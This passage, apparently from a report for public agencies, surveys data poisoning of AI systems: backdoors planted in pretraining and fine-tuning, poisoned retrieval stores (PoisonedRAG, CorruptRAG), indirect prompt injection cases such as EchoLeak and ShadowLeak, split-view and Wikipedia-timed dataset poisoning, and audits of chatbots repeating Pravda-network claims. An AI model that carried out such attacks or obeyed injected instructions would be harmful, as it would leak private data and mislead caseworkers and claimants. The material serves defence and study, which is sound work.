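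Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tracked the effects of poisoning through both stages of training. They pre-trained OLMo, an open-source model, in five sizes from 600 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model received 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. The poisoned documents imitated conversations between a user and an assistant. Since a real attacker would not know how the vendor formats such conversations, the researchers used the formats of other companies' models. After pre-training, they applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO with clean data.

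| Attack | Intended behaviour | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Gibberish after the trigger | Gibberish in up to 100% of answers |
| Context extraction | Repeating the prompt after the trigger | In models above 1 billion parameters, more leakage than a handcrafted attack got from clean models |
| Jailbreaking | Complying with harmful requests after the trigger | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
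| Belief manipulation | Favouring one product or false fact, without a trigger | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

The context extraction attack is both an inbound and an outbound threat, because poisoned data that enters during pretraining could cause a leak years later. If the software has added a claimant's letter to the prompt, a model with this backdoor could reveal the letter to anyone who knows the trigger.

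Belief manipulation is harder to notice because nobody has to enter a trigger. Zhang and colleagues used 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, such as whether Texas is larger than California. For each comparison, they trained the models on 40 questions and tested them on 10 others. The poisoned models gave the attacker's answer the higher probability more often than clean models did.

The researchers also looked for the smallest share of poisoned data that would still have an effect, testing only the gibberish attack. The attack survived post-training at 0.001% of the data, or a million tokens out of 100 billion. That is about two and a half times the 420,000 tokens in the later experiment on document counts. At 0.01%, the attack worked about as well as at 0.1%. Because all five models had the same amount of training data, this experiment cannot show whether the share or the number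 of poisoned tokens matters. The models also processed only about 5% of the data in a full OLMo training run.

Safety training seems to have overwritten the jailbreaking backdoor, although the trigger still often made the answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoor into one of Anthropic's Claude models and safety training failed to remove it. That backdoor was added after pretraining with large amounts of malicious data, so the experiment is an imperfect guide to web poisoning. Its model was also larger and more capable, so the jailbreaking attack that failed on small models could still work on models like it.

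Souly and colleagues ran a smaller test of whether a backdoor survives further training. They took models that switched to German after a trigger and fine-tuned them further on German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%. For Pythia, the full fine-tuning brought it almost to zero. But the researchers knew which behaviour to correct, whereas a vendor or agency that does not suspect a German backdoor has no reason to assemble those examples.

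In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, clean DPO likewise switched off a backdoor from the previous fine-tuning stage at all three model sizes tested. The DPO data consisted of preferences about harmless answers, whereas the backdoor made the model give harmful ones. Most of these results fit the pattern that later training removes a behaviour if its examples directly contradict it. Ordinary safety data teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, but few vendors would think to include examples that teach it not to produce gibberish after a particular made-up word. The results of Hubinger and colleagues are an exception, so the pattern is only a rough guide.

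A newer paper, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), found that general post-training can also weaken the effects of poisoned data. The poison was text that resembles public comments on web pages. For each of three pairs of rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, the researchers wrote 60 short texts in favour of one company, trained on 40 and tested on the other 20. Their five models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and poison made up 0.001% to 0.1% of the training tokens.

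Before post-training, the poison shifted the models' answers by about the same amount at every size. Since the researchers kept the poisoned share of the training data constant, the largest model had processed 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest. If only the number of poisoned tokens mattered, one might expect the larger models to shift more, unless the effect had already levelled off. The idea that a near-constant number is enough to poison a model of any size may therefore fit backdoors better than gradual shifts in preference.

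Clean instruction tuning then reduced the shift, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. Other studies have found larger models more vulnerable to some attacks, including Zhang and colleagues' context extraction attack, so no general rule about size has emerged.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the false or slanted claims. Gibberish is easy to measure in a laboratory, but it may also be easier for a vendor to filter out than a plausible falsehood.

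### Medical misinformation that benchmarks missed

Plausible falsehoods are a more pressing concern for agencies that give advice. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes an experiment that Alber and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine*. They planted false medical statements in a widely used training dataset for language models and studied the resulting models. NYU Langone, an academic medical centre in New York, reports that replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data with misinformation significantly raised the risk of medical harm.

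The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives more of the results. Poisoning 0.001% of the training data increased harmful completions by 4.8% but did not change scores on standard language benchmarks. This effect is much weaker than gibberish in nearly every answer, but a false statement about a drug can mislead any user who asks about that drug, whereas a backdoor works only when someone enters the trigger.

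A general benchmark contains few questions on the topics the attacker chose, so an agency would have to test its chatbot on the agency's own subject matter. Even then, a set of 200 questions about benefits might not cover the one rule that someone had falsified.

Alber and colleagues also tried screening the model's answers by checking medical claims against a biomedical knowledge graph, a structured database of relations between things such as drugs and diseases. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the screen caught 91.9% of harmful content, and 81.3% of what it flagged was harmful. In a service where harmful answers are rarer than in the test material, false alarms would make up a larger share of its flags.

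This kind of screening suits medicine because researchers have spent years compiling such databases. A benefits agency would first have to build a structured database of its own rules, then update it when the law changes.

### Fraud classifiers and other conventional models

The benefits agency's fraud classifier learns from thousands of records with a fixed set of fields, not billions of tokens, so the results from language models may not apply to it. Kühlem and colleagues' insurance backdoors worked well on only one of two datasets.

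Whether a fixed number of records can plant a backdoor in a conventional classifier may depend on how the agency trains it. The earlier example of 40 false claims with an odd abbreviation in the employer field shows why. Training software commonly adds a penalty for large weights, to stop the model from memorising oddities. The 40 claims push the abbreviation's weight w downwards, and the penalty pulls it back towards zero. If the other weights stay fixed and the penalty is ½sw², the two forces balance when

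−w = 40 × p ÷ s

where p is the probability of fraud that the finished model assigns to a claim with the abbreviation, and s is the strength of the penalty compared with the loss on a single record. With s = 1, w comes to about −5. A typical fraud's total then drops from 3 to about −2, and its probability of fraud from 95% to 12%.

Some software adds up the losses on all records, so s stays at 1 however many honest claims the agency collects. Other software averages them. If the developer leaves the penalty setting unchanged in that software, s grows in proportion to the number of records, and honest data dilutes the poison. The table shows the probability of fraud for a triggered claim in each case.

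| Honest claims | Software adds up the losses | Software averages the losses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12% | 12% |
| 100,000 | 12% | 62% |
| 1 million | 12% | 93% |

In the right-hand column, the backdoor almost disappears at a million claims. This is only a calculation for a simple model, and an agency could not safely rely on the effect as a defence. The same penalty would suppress genuine warning signs that occur in only 40 claims, so a developer with a large archive has good reason to weaken it. An attacker can also submit more claims.

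Agencies may also use language models for classification, such as sorting letters into complaints and routine enquiries. The fine-tuning results are more relevant to this use. Souly and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wan and colleagues (2023) used 100 poisoned examples to make T5, a language model from Google, treat a phrase chosen by the attacker as negative. A similar attack could cause a sorting tool to misclassify every letter that mentions a particular office or employer.

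### Results for agencies and results for vendors

The fine-tuning experiments apply most directly to an agency that adapts a model it has bought. Suppose a contractor supplies 5,000 questions and answers for the benefits chatbot. Ninety poisoned examples would make up 1.8% of the set, and one employee could write them in a few days. Expanding the set to 50,000 would probably not make the attack much harder if the same employee still had access. The agency would do better to record who wrote each example and have a second person review it. Because the order of the data affects the result, the agency could also place the examples it trusts most at the end of training.

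The Llama comparison is relevant to any agency that chooses a model by its benchmark scores, whether it fine-tunes or not.

The experiments on pretraining mainly concern the vendor, which decides how to filter web text and conduct post-training. An agency can ask the vendor whether anyone has tested for planted behaviours after post-training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could test for this by planting harmless backdoors in large training runs and checking which survive.

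## Laboratory tests of poisoned documents and live inputs

Poisoned training data has no effect until someone trains a model on it, but a poisoned document in the retrieval store can change the next answer, because the software searches the store every time someone asks a question.

### How a retrieval system answers a question

Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The benefits agency's chatbot would work in four steps:

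1. Before anyone asks a question, the software splits each document into passages. An encoder, usually a small model, turns each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. When a caseworker asks a question, the software turns it into an embedding too, scores every passage by its similarity to the question and keeps the best ones, often five.
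3. In many systems, a second model called a reranker reads each of these passages alongside the question and discards the less useful ones.
4. The software puts the remaining passages and the question into one prompt, and the language model writes an answer from them.

One common similarity score multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a question about proof of income for the self-employed has the embedding (0.9, 0.4). A manual section on self-employment at (0.8, 0.5) scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.92, and a page on housing at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.45. A letter that repeats the question almost word for word might have the same embedding and score 0.97, ahead of the manual.

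The score measures whether a passage is about the question, not whether it is true. Because the prompt has room for only a few passages, each planted one displaces a genuine one, so an attacker can hide the right answer as well as supply a wrong one. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) points out that this displacement can happen before the model acts on any malicious instruction.

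### Five false texts among millions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, tested how few documents an attacker needs to plant. They used three public collections, two from Wikipedia with 2.7 million and 5.2 million passages, and one from web pages with 8.8 million. For each collection they picked 100 factual questions, chose a wrong answer to each, and planted five texts per question. In the harder version, the attacker could not read the collection or query the retriever or the language model. Each planted text consisted of the question and about 30 words, written by GPT-4, that stated the wrong answer as fact.

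With Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three collections. Across eight language models, the rate ranged from 88% to 99%. Without an attack, the PaLM 2 system answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly.

Five texts are about 0.0002% of the smallest collection, yet the planted texts filled 96% of the places in the prompt. The attack worked about as well on a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. Clean data protects a retrieval store only if it can be retrieved in place of the planted texts, so a million extra pages about housing would not affect a question about self-employment. Similarly, clean training data weakens a backdoor only if it contains the trigger.

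Zou and colleagues also tested parts of the attack separately on the smallest collection:

| Content of each planted text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 3% |
| The false statement alone | 69% |
| An instruction to give the wrong answer to the question | 62% |
| The question and the false statement | 97% |

Planting the question alone failed because the text the software retrieved contained no false answer. Planting the false statement alone often failed because the software did not retrieve it. The full attack, which combined the two, was also more effective than planting an explicit instruction, so a filter that looks only for hidden instructions would miss it.

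An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the poisoning too. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 other questions, the planted texts appeared in the search results for 0.3% of them and did not change any answers.

The four defences tested in *PoisonedRAG* included rewording the question before searching, which lowered the attack's success rates only to between 79% and 93%. Deleting exact duplicates made no difference, because GPT-4 had written each text separately. Filtering by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, could not catch most planted texts without also discarding many genuine ones. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) reports that a perplexity filter built on GPT-2, an older language model, did even worse, missing every PoisonedRAG passage planted in the smallest collection.

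The fourth defence was to retrieve more passages. With 50 passages in the prompt, only about a tenth were false, but the attack still succeeded 41% of the time on one of the Wikipedia collections. Longer prompts also take more computation to process, and an attacker can respond by planting more texts.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, an attack that uses only one planted text per question. According to *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, one version presents the false answer as a correction that the latest data confirms. Such a text would fit in well among a benefits agency's documents, because income limits and forms change often and many genuine documents also announce that an older rule no longer applies.

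### Lower success rates in more realistic tests

Later researchers found that the original experiments favoured the attacker. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) repeated the PoisonedRAG attack on the smallest collection with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The attack succeeded 62% of the time, down from 97% in the original experiment, a drop they attribute mainly to the change of language model. They then added more passages containing the correct answers. A search of the original collection typically found only one correct passage among its top five. With more correct passages, the false ones appeared less often in the results, and when they did appear, the correct passages contradicted them more.

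In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) added the splitting and reranking that many working systems use to tests of PoisonedRAG. Splitting can separate the part of a planted document that matches the question from the part that contains the false answer. The reranker then tends to reject both fragments, because it gives higher scores to passages that answer the question on their own. Across three collections and six language models, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 84–93% to 12–17%. *Confundo* (2026) similarly criticizes many earlier experiments for using documents too short to need splitting.

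The table compares PoisonedRAG with a stronger attack from each study, all on questions from the smallest collection.

| Test conditions | PoisonedRAG | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xin and colleagues, original collection | 62% | 88% (CorruptRAG) |
| Some correct passages added | 11% | 50% |
| Many correct passages added | 3% | 20% |
| Nie and colleagues, no splitting or reranking | 86–93% | 91–96% (their own attack) |
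| Splitting and reranking | 12–15% | 92–96% |

Nie and colleagues designed their attack so that each short stretch of a planted document matches the question and contains the false answer, so the attack still works after the document is split. The attacker needs either a publicly available reranker similar to the agency's or access to the scores from the agency's own reranker. The low success rates for PoisonedRAG therefore show that an old attack fails in a pipeline it was not built for, but they are little evidence of how well an attacker who plans for that pipeline would do.

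The high rates also warrant caution because they come from the people who designed the attack. When Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG and two other attacks, they got lower rates than the original papers had reported. The passages were also short, at 128 to 512 characters (roughly 20 to 80 words). A store with longer passages would split fewer planted documents, so the older attacks might do better there.

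In tests by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, adding correct passages helped against every attack in the table. An agency could apply this by checking how many of its documents state each of its most important rules. If the regulation, the manual and the staff training notes all state the income limit, a forged letter has to compete with all three. A rule that appears in only one circular has about as little protection as the questions in the original experiment. But the copies have to agree, and a store full of outdated manuals would help the attacker.

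Of ten models in the benchmark, Anthropic's Claude resisted false passages markedly better than the others. Attacks also worked less well in longer conversations. In these, the software rewrites each question to include what the user said earlier, so it searches for something slightly different from what the attacker expected.

### Why models follow instructions in documents

PoisonedRAG's texts only make false claims, whereas indirect prompt injection hides instructions in stored documents or live inputs. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruitment system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text instructing the model to approve the application, and the model may do so.

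In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote that prompt injection is often wrongly compared to SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for something like a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Language models can't separate instructions from data this way, because they only predict what comes next in a single run of text. Developers can mark a document as data or train the model to give it less weight, but these measures only make the model less likely to follow instructions in the document. David C thinks there may never be a complete fix, and that a language model may not be suitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

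The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that helps governments with cybersecurity, published the white paper *Prompt Injections* (2026) for US state, local, tribal and territorial governments. The paper says these attacks are likely a growing threat because such governments have adopted generative AI so widely. The center's announcement, *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026), gives the same technical reason as David C: current models cannot reliably tell legitimate instructions from malicious ones. It adds that the attacks often require little skill.

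The announcement describes the report's examples as real-world cases in which attackers stole data or took unauthorised actions. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* describes several of them as proofs of concept, which show that an attack is possible but not how often it happens. In one example that did reach a released product, a July 2025 update to Amazon's coding assistant contained instructions to delete files and cloud data. Amazon issued a patch two days later.

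### EchoLeak: an incoming email that could cause a leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches a user's emails and files to answer questions. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw in it, which became known as EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain how it worked. An outside attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions that looked like normal business text. The email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. Copilot then followed the instructions and put confidential information into its answer in a form that made the employee's software send it to the attacker's server, without the employee clicking on anything.

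In EchoLeak, researchers got past three defenses that Microsoft already had in a widely used product: a filter for injected instructions, a filter for links and a restriction on which websites the software could contact. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers by May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and reported no known attacks on customers.

Researchers have found similar flaws before and since. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a February 2024 attack on Copilot that also began with an email but required the user to click a link. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, in which hidden instructions in an email could make ChatGPT's research tool send out data from a connected Gmail account. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so monitoring on the victim's own computers and network could miss it. OpenAI fixed the flaw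 in August 2025, and there was no evidence of a campaign against real users.

These cases show that malicious incoming data can lead to leaks. An agency could record such an incident as a data breach and never learn that it began with an incoming document. This link also makes the two threats harder to rank, because an agency that neglects incoming data to concentrate on leaks leaves open one of the ways leaks start.

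*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* divides EchoLeak into four elements: an email from outside, an assistant with access to internal content, a model that follows instructions in retrieved text, and a way for data to get out. Removing any one of them would have stopped the leak. The agency can therefore prevent some leaks without recognising the malicious document, for example by keeping claimants' letters away from an assistant that can open other people's files.

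Causing a false answer requires less than causing a data leak, because a forged rule in the retrieval store can mislead caseworkers even if the chatbot has no access to private files and no internet connection. Tools that monitor for sensitive data leaving the agency would not detect the forged rule, because no sensitive data leaves.

### Poisoned memory

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, often by using other software. Some agents save past tasks and their solutions in a memory. When they get a new task, they look up similar ones, much as a document search finds similar text. Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that PoisonedRAG and similar attacks worked on such a memory with few changes and had high success rates. Their tests covered only agents built around retrieval. Zou and colleagues tested an agent that searched documents, not its own memory, and got attack success rates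 of 52% to 72%, well below those for the simpler system.

Memory creates an extra problem because the agent adds to it, often without anyone reviewing what it saves. Suppose an agent processes a forged letter and saves the conclusion that a certain employer's payslips need no checking. Deleting the letter would leave that conclusion in memory for the next claim.

According to Help Net Security, the Center for Internet Security warns that injected instructions can persist in an agent's database across sessions and reach other applications. One of its examples is Morris II, a demonstration of a self-spreading attack. An email with malicious instructions entered an AI email assistant's retrieval database, and the assistant wrote new emails containing the instructions and sensitive information. The evidence on poisoned memory comes mostly from demonstrations like this, so it supports caution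 about letting agents write to shared memory but cannot show how common the problem is.

### Comparison with poisoned training data

| | Poisoned document in a retrieval store | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A way to get one or a few documents into the store | A way to get examples into the vendor's or agency's training set |
| Speed | Works once the software has indexed the document | Works only after the next training run and release |
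| Persistence | Lasts while the document stays in the store and ranks highly | Can last as long as the model, unless later training overwrites it |
| Ease of removal | Delete the document, its index entries and anything derived from it | Retrain the model, or train it against a behaviour that someone has identified |

For an agency that buys its model, the biggest practical difference between these attacks is the access they require. *DenialRAG* (2026) lists company wikis, shared documents and material from third parties as possible entry points, none of which requires access to the model, its instructions or the servers. At the benefits agency, a claimant might only have to send a letter. Poisoning a vendor's training data is less certain to work, because the attacker has to get past the vendor's filters and the effect has to survive post-training. Fine-tuning data falls in between, because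 an insider could add 90 bad examples but a member of the public usually could not.

Poisoning documents also works faster than poisoning training data, since an attacker who wants to influence a decision this week can't wait for the vendor's next model. A malicious live input can work just as quickly, but it normally affects only the case in which it appears, unless the software saves it to a store or memory.

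Defenders can remove poisoned text more easily from a retrieval system than from a trained model. Retrieval software can record which passages it put into the prompt for each answer, so staff can trace a false answer to a particular letter and delete that letter. They cannot trace a trained model's answer in the same way to one page among billions of tokens. But someone still has to notice the mistake, and Zou and colleagues warn that checking passages by hand after every wrong answer is slow because wrong answers have many other causes.

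The record should come from the retrieval software, not from the sources the model cites, because injected instructions can tell the model to leave a document out, as they did in EchoLeak. The agency also needs the record after it deletes the poisoned document, to find the claims that caseworkers decided using false answers.

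## Measurements of public data sources and of chatbots in use

In the experiments described so far, the researchers put the false documents into the training set or retrieval store themselves. The results show what poison does once it is in place, but not whether an outsider could put it there. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) investigates whether an outsider could do so for ten public image datasets and for Wikipedia.

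### Buying a dataset's dead links

Many maintainers of captioned-image datasets publish only a list of web addresses and captions, and users download the pictures from the original websites. This avoids storage costs and some copyright and privacy problems, but the websites can change after the list is published. When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put a different picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer saw one picture and later users receive another. The attacker can't change the captions but can pick domains whose captions suit the attack. The attacker also doesn't need to guess when a victim will download the dataset, since every later download fetches the new picture.

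In May and August 2022, the researchers looked up every domain in the datasets and checked which expired ones were for sale. At 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 of its 408 million images, for $60 a year. The table shows what $1,000 would buy. The image counts are approximate minimums calculated from the published percentages.

| Dataset | Released | Images listed | Share for $1,000 | Images controlled |
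|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 0.61% | 600 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.01% | 230,000 |

Older datasets generally have more dead links, but new ones have them too. COYO-700M took almost a year to collect, and on the day it was released, $1,000 would have bought control of about 0.1% of its images.

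Shares this small can be enough to poison a model. The researchers replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. An attacker could have bought the web addresses of all 1,000 images for $1,000. The model misclassified a chosen picture in the intended way 60% of the time. A second attack, meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe, succeeded more than 90% of the time.

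The team also bought six expired domains from each dataset, returned an error message to every visitor and logged the requests. To exclude ordinary web crawlers, they counted a download only when one internet address requested at least 90% of the images they controlled in that dataset. Even with this restriction, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. They did not establish what anyone trained on those downloads.

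Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. They searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and were serving different pictures. The only match belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. For LAION-400M they inspected only a sample of the changed domains, and the search ended in 2022.

After the researchers' warning, six of the datasets began to include hashes, which are digital fingerprints that let a downloader reject a changed image. The most popular download tool also gained an option to check them. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared still had no hashes.

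These measurements apply most directly to models trained on images. A benefits chatbot learns mostly from text, much of which vendors take from archives such as Common Crawl, a public collection of copied web pages. An attacker can publish a page without buying an old domain, but no published list guarantees that the archive will copy it. Defense is also harder, because nobody has a trusted original to compare the page with.

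### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids automated copying of the live site and instead publishes complete snapshots on a schedule that attackers can use. It publishes snapshots of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken during those minutes preserves it. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning poisoning" for malicious edits timed to be captured in a snapshot.

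A snapshot takes nearly a day, and the software works through the articles in the same order and at almost the same speed each time. The attacker can therefore estimate

time of copying ≈ start of this snapshot + delay before the article's turn in the last snapshot

Software that reached an article nine hours after starting on 1 June should reach it about nine hours after starting on 20 June. Most of the researchers' predictions were correct to within about 30 minutes. The copying times in past snapshots were uncertain by about another 30 minutes, so an attacker should on average predict the copying time to within an hour. In 18 months of edit history, roughly 32% of reversals came more than an hour after the edit.

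The researchers combined these figures to estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. The attacker would have to edit every article to do that, and Wikipedia would block the account long before then. For any one article, 6.5% is better understood as the average chance that a single edit ends up in a given snapshot.

The estimate may be too low because it treats an edit as too late if there is any chance that the software had already copied the article, and because it ignores the option of repeating an edit after volunteers remove it. But it also leaves out bans and limits on rapid editing, and the researchers chose the best timing with hindsight, both of which could make it too high. They measured the snapshot schedule and the speed of reversals, but inferred the success rate because they considered it unethical to vandalise the site as a test.

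Many smaller editions looked more vulnerable. Of 35 other languages, 22 had a higher estimated rate than English, and the highest was 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so the timing is easier to predict.

Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness. Carlini and colleagues recommended copying articles in random order or delaying each snapshot by a day to include trusted editors' corrections, but they reported no change to the process.

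### The Pravda network

An attacker who wants to influence chatbots can also publish a lot of text and wait for them to pick it up. The best-documented suspect is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) investigated it for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. Their full report, which the AI Incident Database (2025) reposted, says that Viginum, a French government agency, traced the network to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year, yet one of the network's English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month.

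The American Sunlight Project concluded that the sites were probably meant for AI models rather than people, and called the tactic "large language model (LLM) grooming". The sites' lack of readers fits this theory but doesn't prove it, because a contractor paid to produce articles might publish just as many that nobody reads.

Leaked documents give more direct evidence of another Russian organisation's intentions. According to Главком's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, a Ukrainian news report that draws on Bloomberg, the sanctioned Social Design Agency planned about 200,000 web pages for Germany, partly to "train" six AI platforms. The documents do not show that the plan worked.

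Pravda material has reached Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Finnish company CheckFirst, counted 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 pages in 44 languages. Russian-language pages had 922 of the links, Ukrainian 580 and English 133. Unlike a frontrunning edit, these links can stay in place through many snapshots. But a link doesn't necessarily mean that the page contains false information. Many of the Russian-language pages were biographies or covered local politics, and an editor may have cited a Pravda site for an accurate date.

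### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. For each claim, they gave every chatbot a neutral question, a question that presented the claim as true, and a prompt designed to elicit misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to Pravda articles that contained false claims.

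Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got very different results a few weeks later. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok each of 13 questions four times from each of two cities, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Of the 34 answers (8%) that cited a Pravda site, only four used it to support a false claim.

The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap. One of the NewsGuard prompts, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", falsely assumed that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it and requested a yes or no, which invites the chatbot to check the claim instead of explaining it. Sadeghi and Blachez published no separate results for the three kinds of prompt. If their neutral prompts had produced false answers 5% of the time,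 the other two kinds would have needed an average rate of about 48% to reach the overall figure. Both audits could therefore be roughly right for the questions they used.

The two studies also scored answers differently. Sadeghi and Blachez counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted it only if it confirmed the claim. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all of its audit prompts and for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters.

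The study collected 416 answers, but most of the chatbots gave nearly the same answer each time, so the repetitions added little information about how chatbots respond to other claims. The results also depended heavily on the product. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 Pravda citations. Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers, but never cited Pravda, so counting links to a network is a poor way to measure how often a chatbot misleads people.

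### Gaps in the news

Alyukov and colleagues think the citations resulted from data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. All 34 came in response to NewsGuard's prompts or to very specific questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia. Three questions about widely debunked claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, produced none. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have affected answers on all kinds of topics.

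This is good evidence that the network had not dominated the chatbots' answers in general. It is weaker evidence against manipulation, because planted text works best in a data void, where there are few correct passages on the topic. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target such gaps, but doubt that Pravda does, since it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the topic. Whether Pravda targets the gaps deliberately makes little difference to an agency that receives a false answer.

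Later results fit the data-void explanation. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. The 300 queries covered five subjects, including peace talks and refugees, in five languages. Only two links led to the Pravda network, but 18% of the answers cited a source attributed to the Russian state, such as the broadcaster RT. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for requests that demanded support for a fixed opinion. These figures measure citations, and an answer that cites the Russian foreign ministry may still be accurate.

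The British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models in 2026. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, about one answer in six supported or amplified claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda outlet under EU sanctions. A further 31% used the outlet's narratives without naming the source, and 52% refuted them.

*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), reports the most recent audit, from October. GDI commissioned questions on topics that pro-Kremlin sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48%. As a share of all 128 answers, that is about 20% for Claude and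 34% for Mistral, so even within one audit, counting every repeated claim instead of only those presented as true roughly doubles Mistral's rate and more than triples Claude's.

| Audit | Questions | What the auditors counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, 450 answers | One-third neutral, two-thirds leading or manipulative | False claim repeated, sometimes with a caveat | 34% |
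| Alyukov and colleagues, 416 answers | Yes-or-no questions, many on obscure claims | False claim confirmed | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, 300 answers | Broad subjects, one-third neutral | Russian state source cited | 18% |
| Demos, as reported by InternetUA, 3,000 answers | Claims from one sanctioned outlet | Claim supported or amplified | About 17% |
| GDI, 128 answers per model | Data voids only | Claim repeated | 70% and 71% |
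| GDI, same answers | Data voids only | Claim presented as true | 20% and 34% |

No two audits used the same questions, products and scoring rules, so the percentages do not show that chatbots got better after the first audit or worse in 2026. The auditors also chose topics on which they expected problems, so the percentages do not measure how often ordinary users receive false answers.

The little evidence from real users concerns clicks. 24tv.ua's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою*, another Ukrainian news report, cites web analytics showing that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to Russian state or pro-Kremlin sites under EU sanctions in the last quarter of 2025. Almost a tenth of the click-throughs to one Pravda site came from Claude. The figures don't show what the chatbots had told users before they clicked.

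### Live search and training

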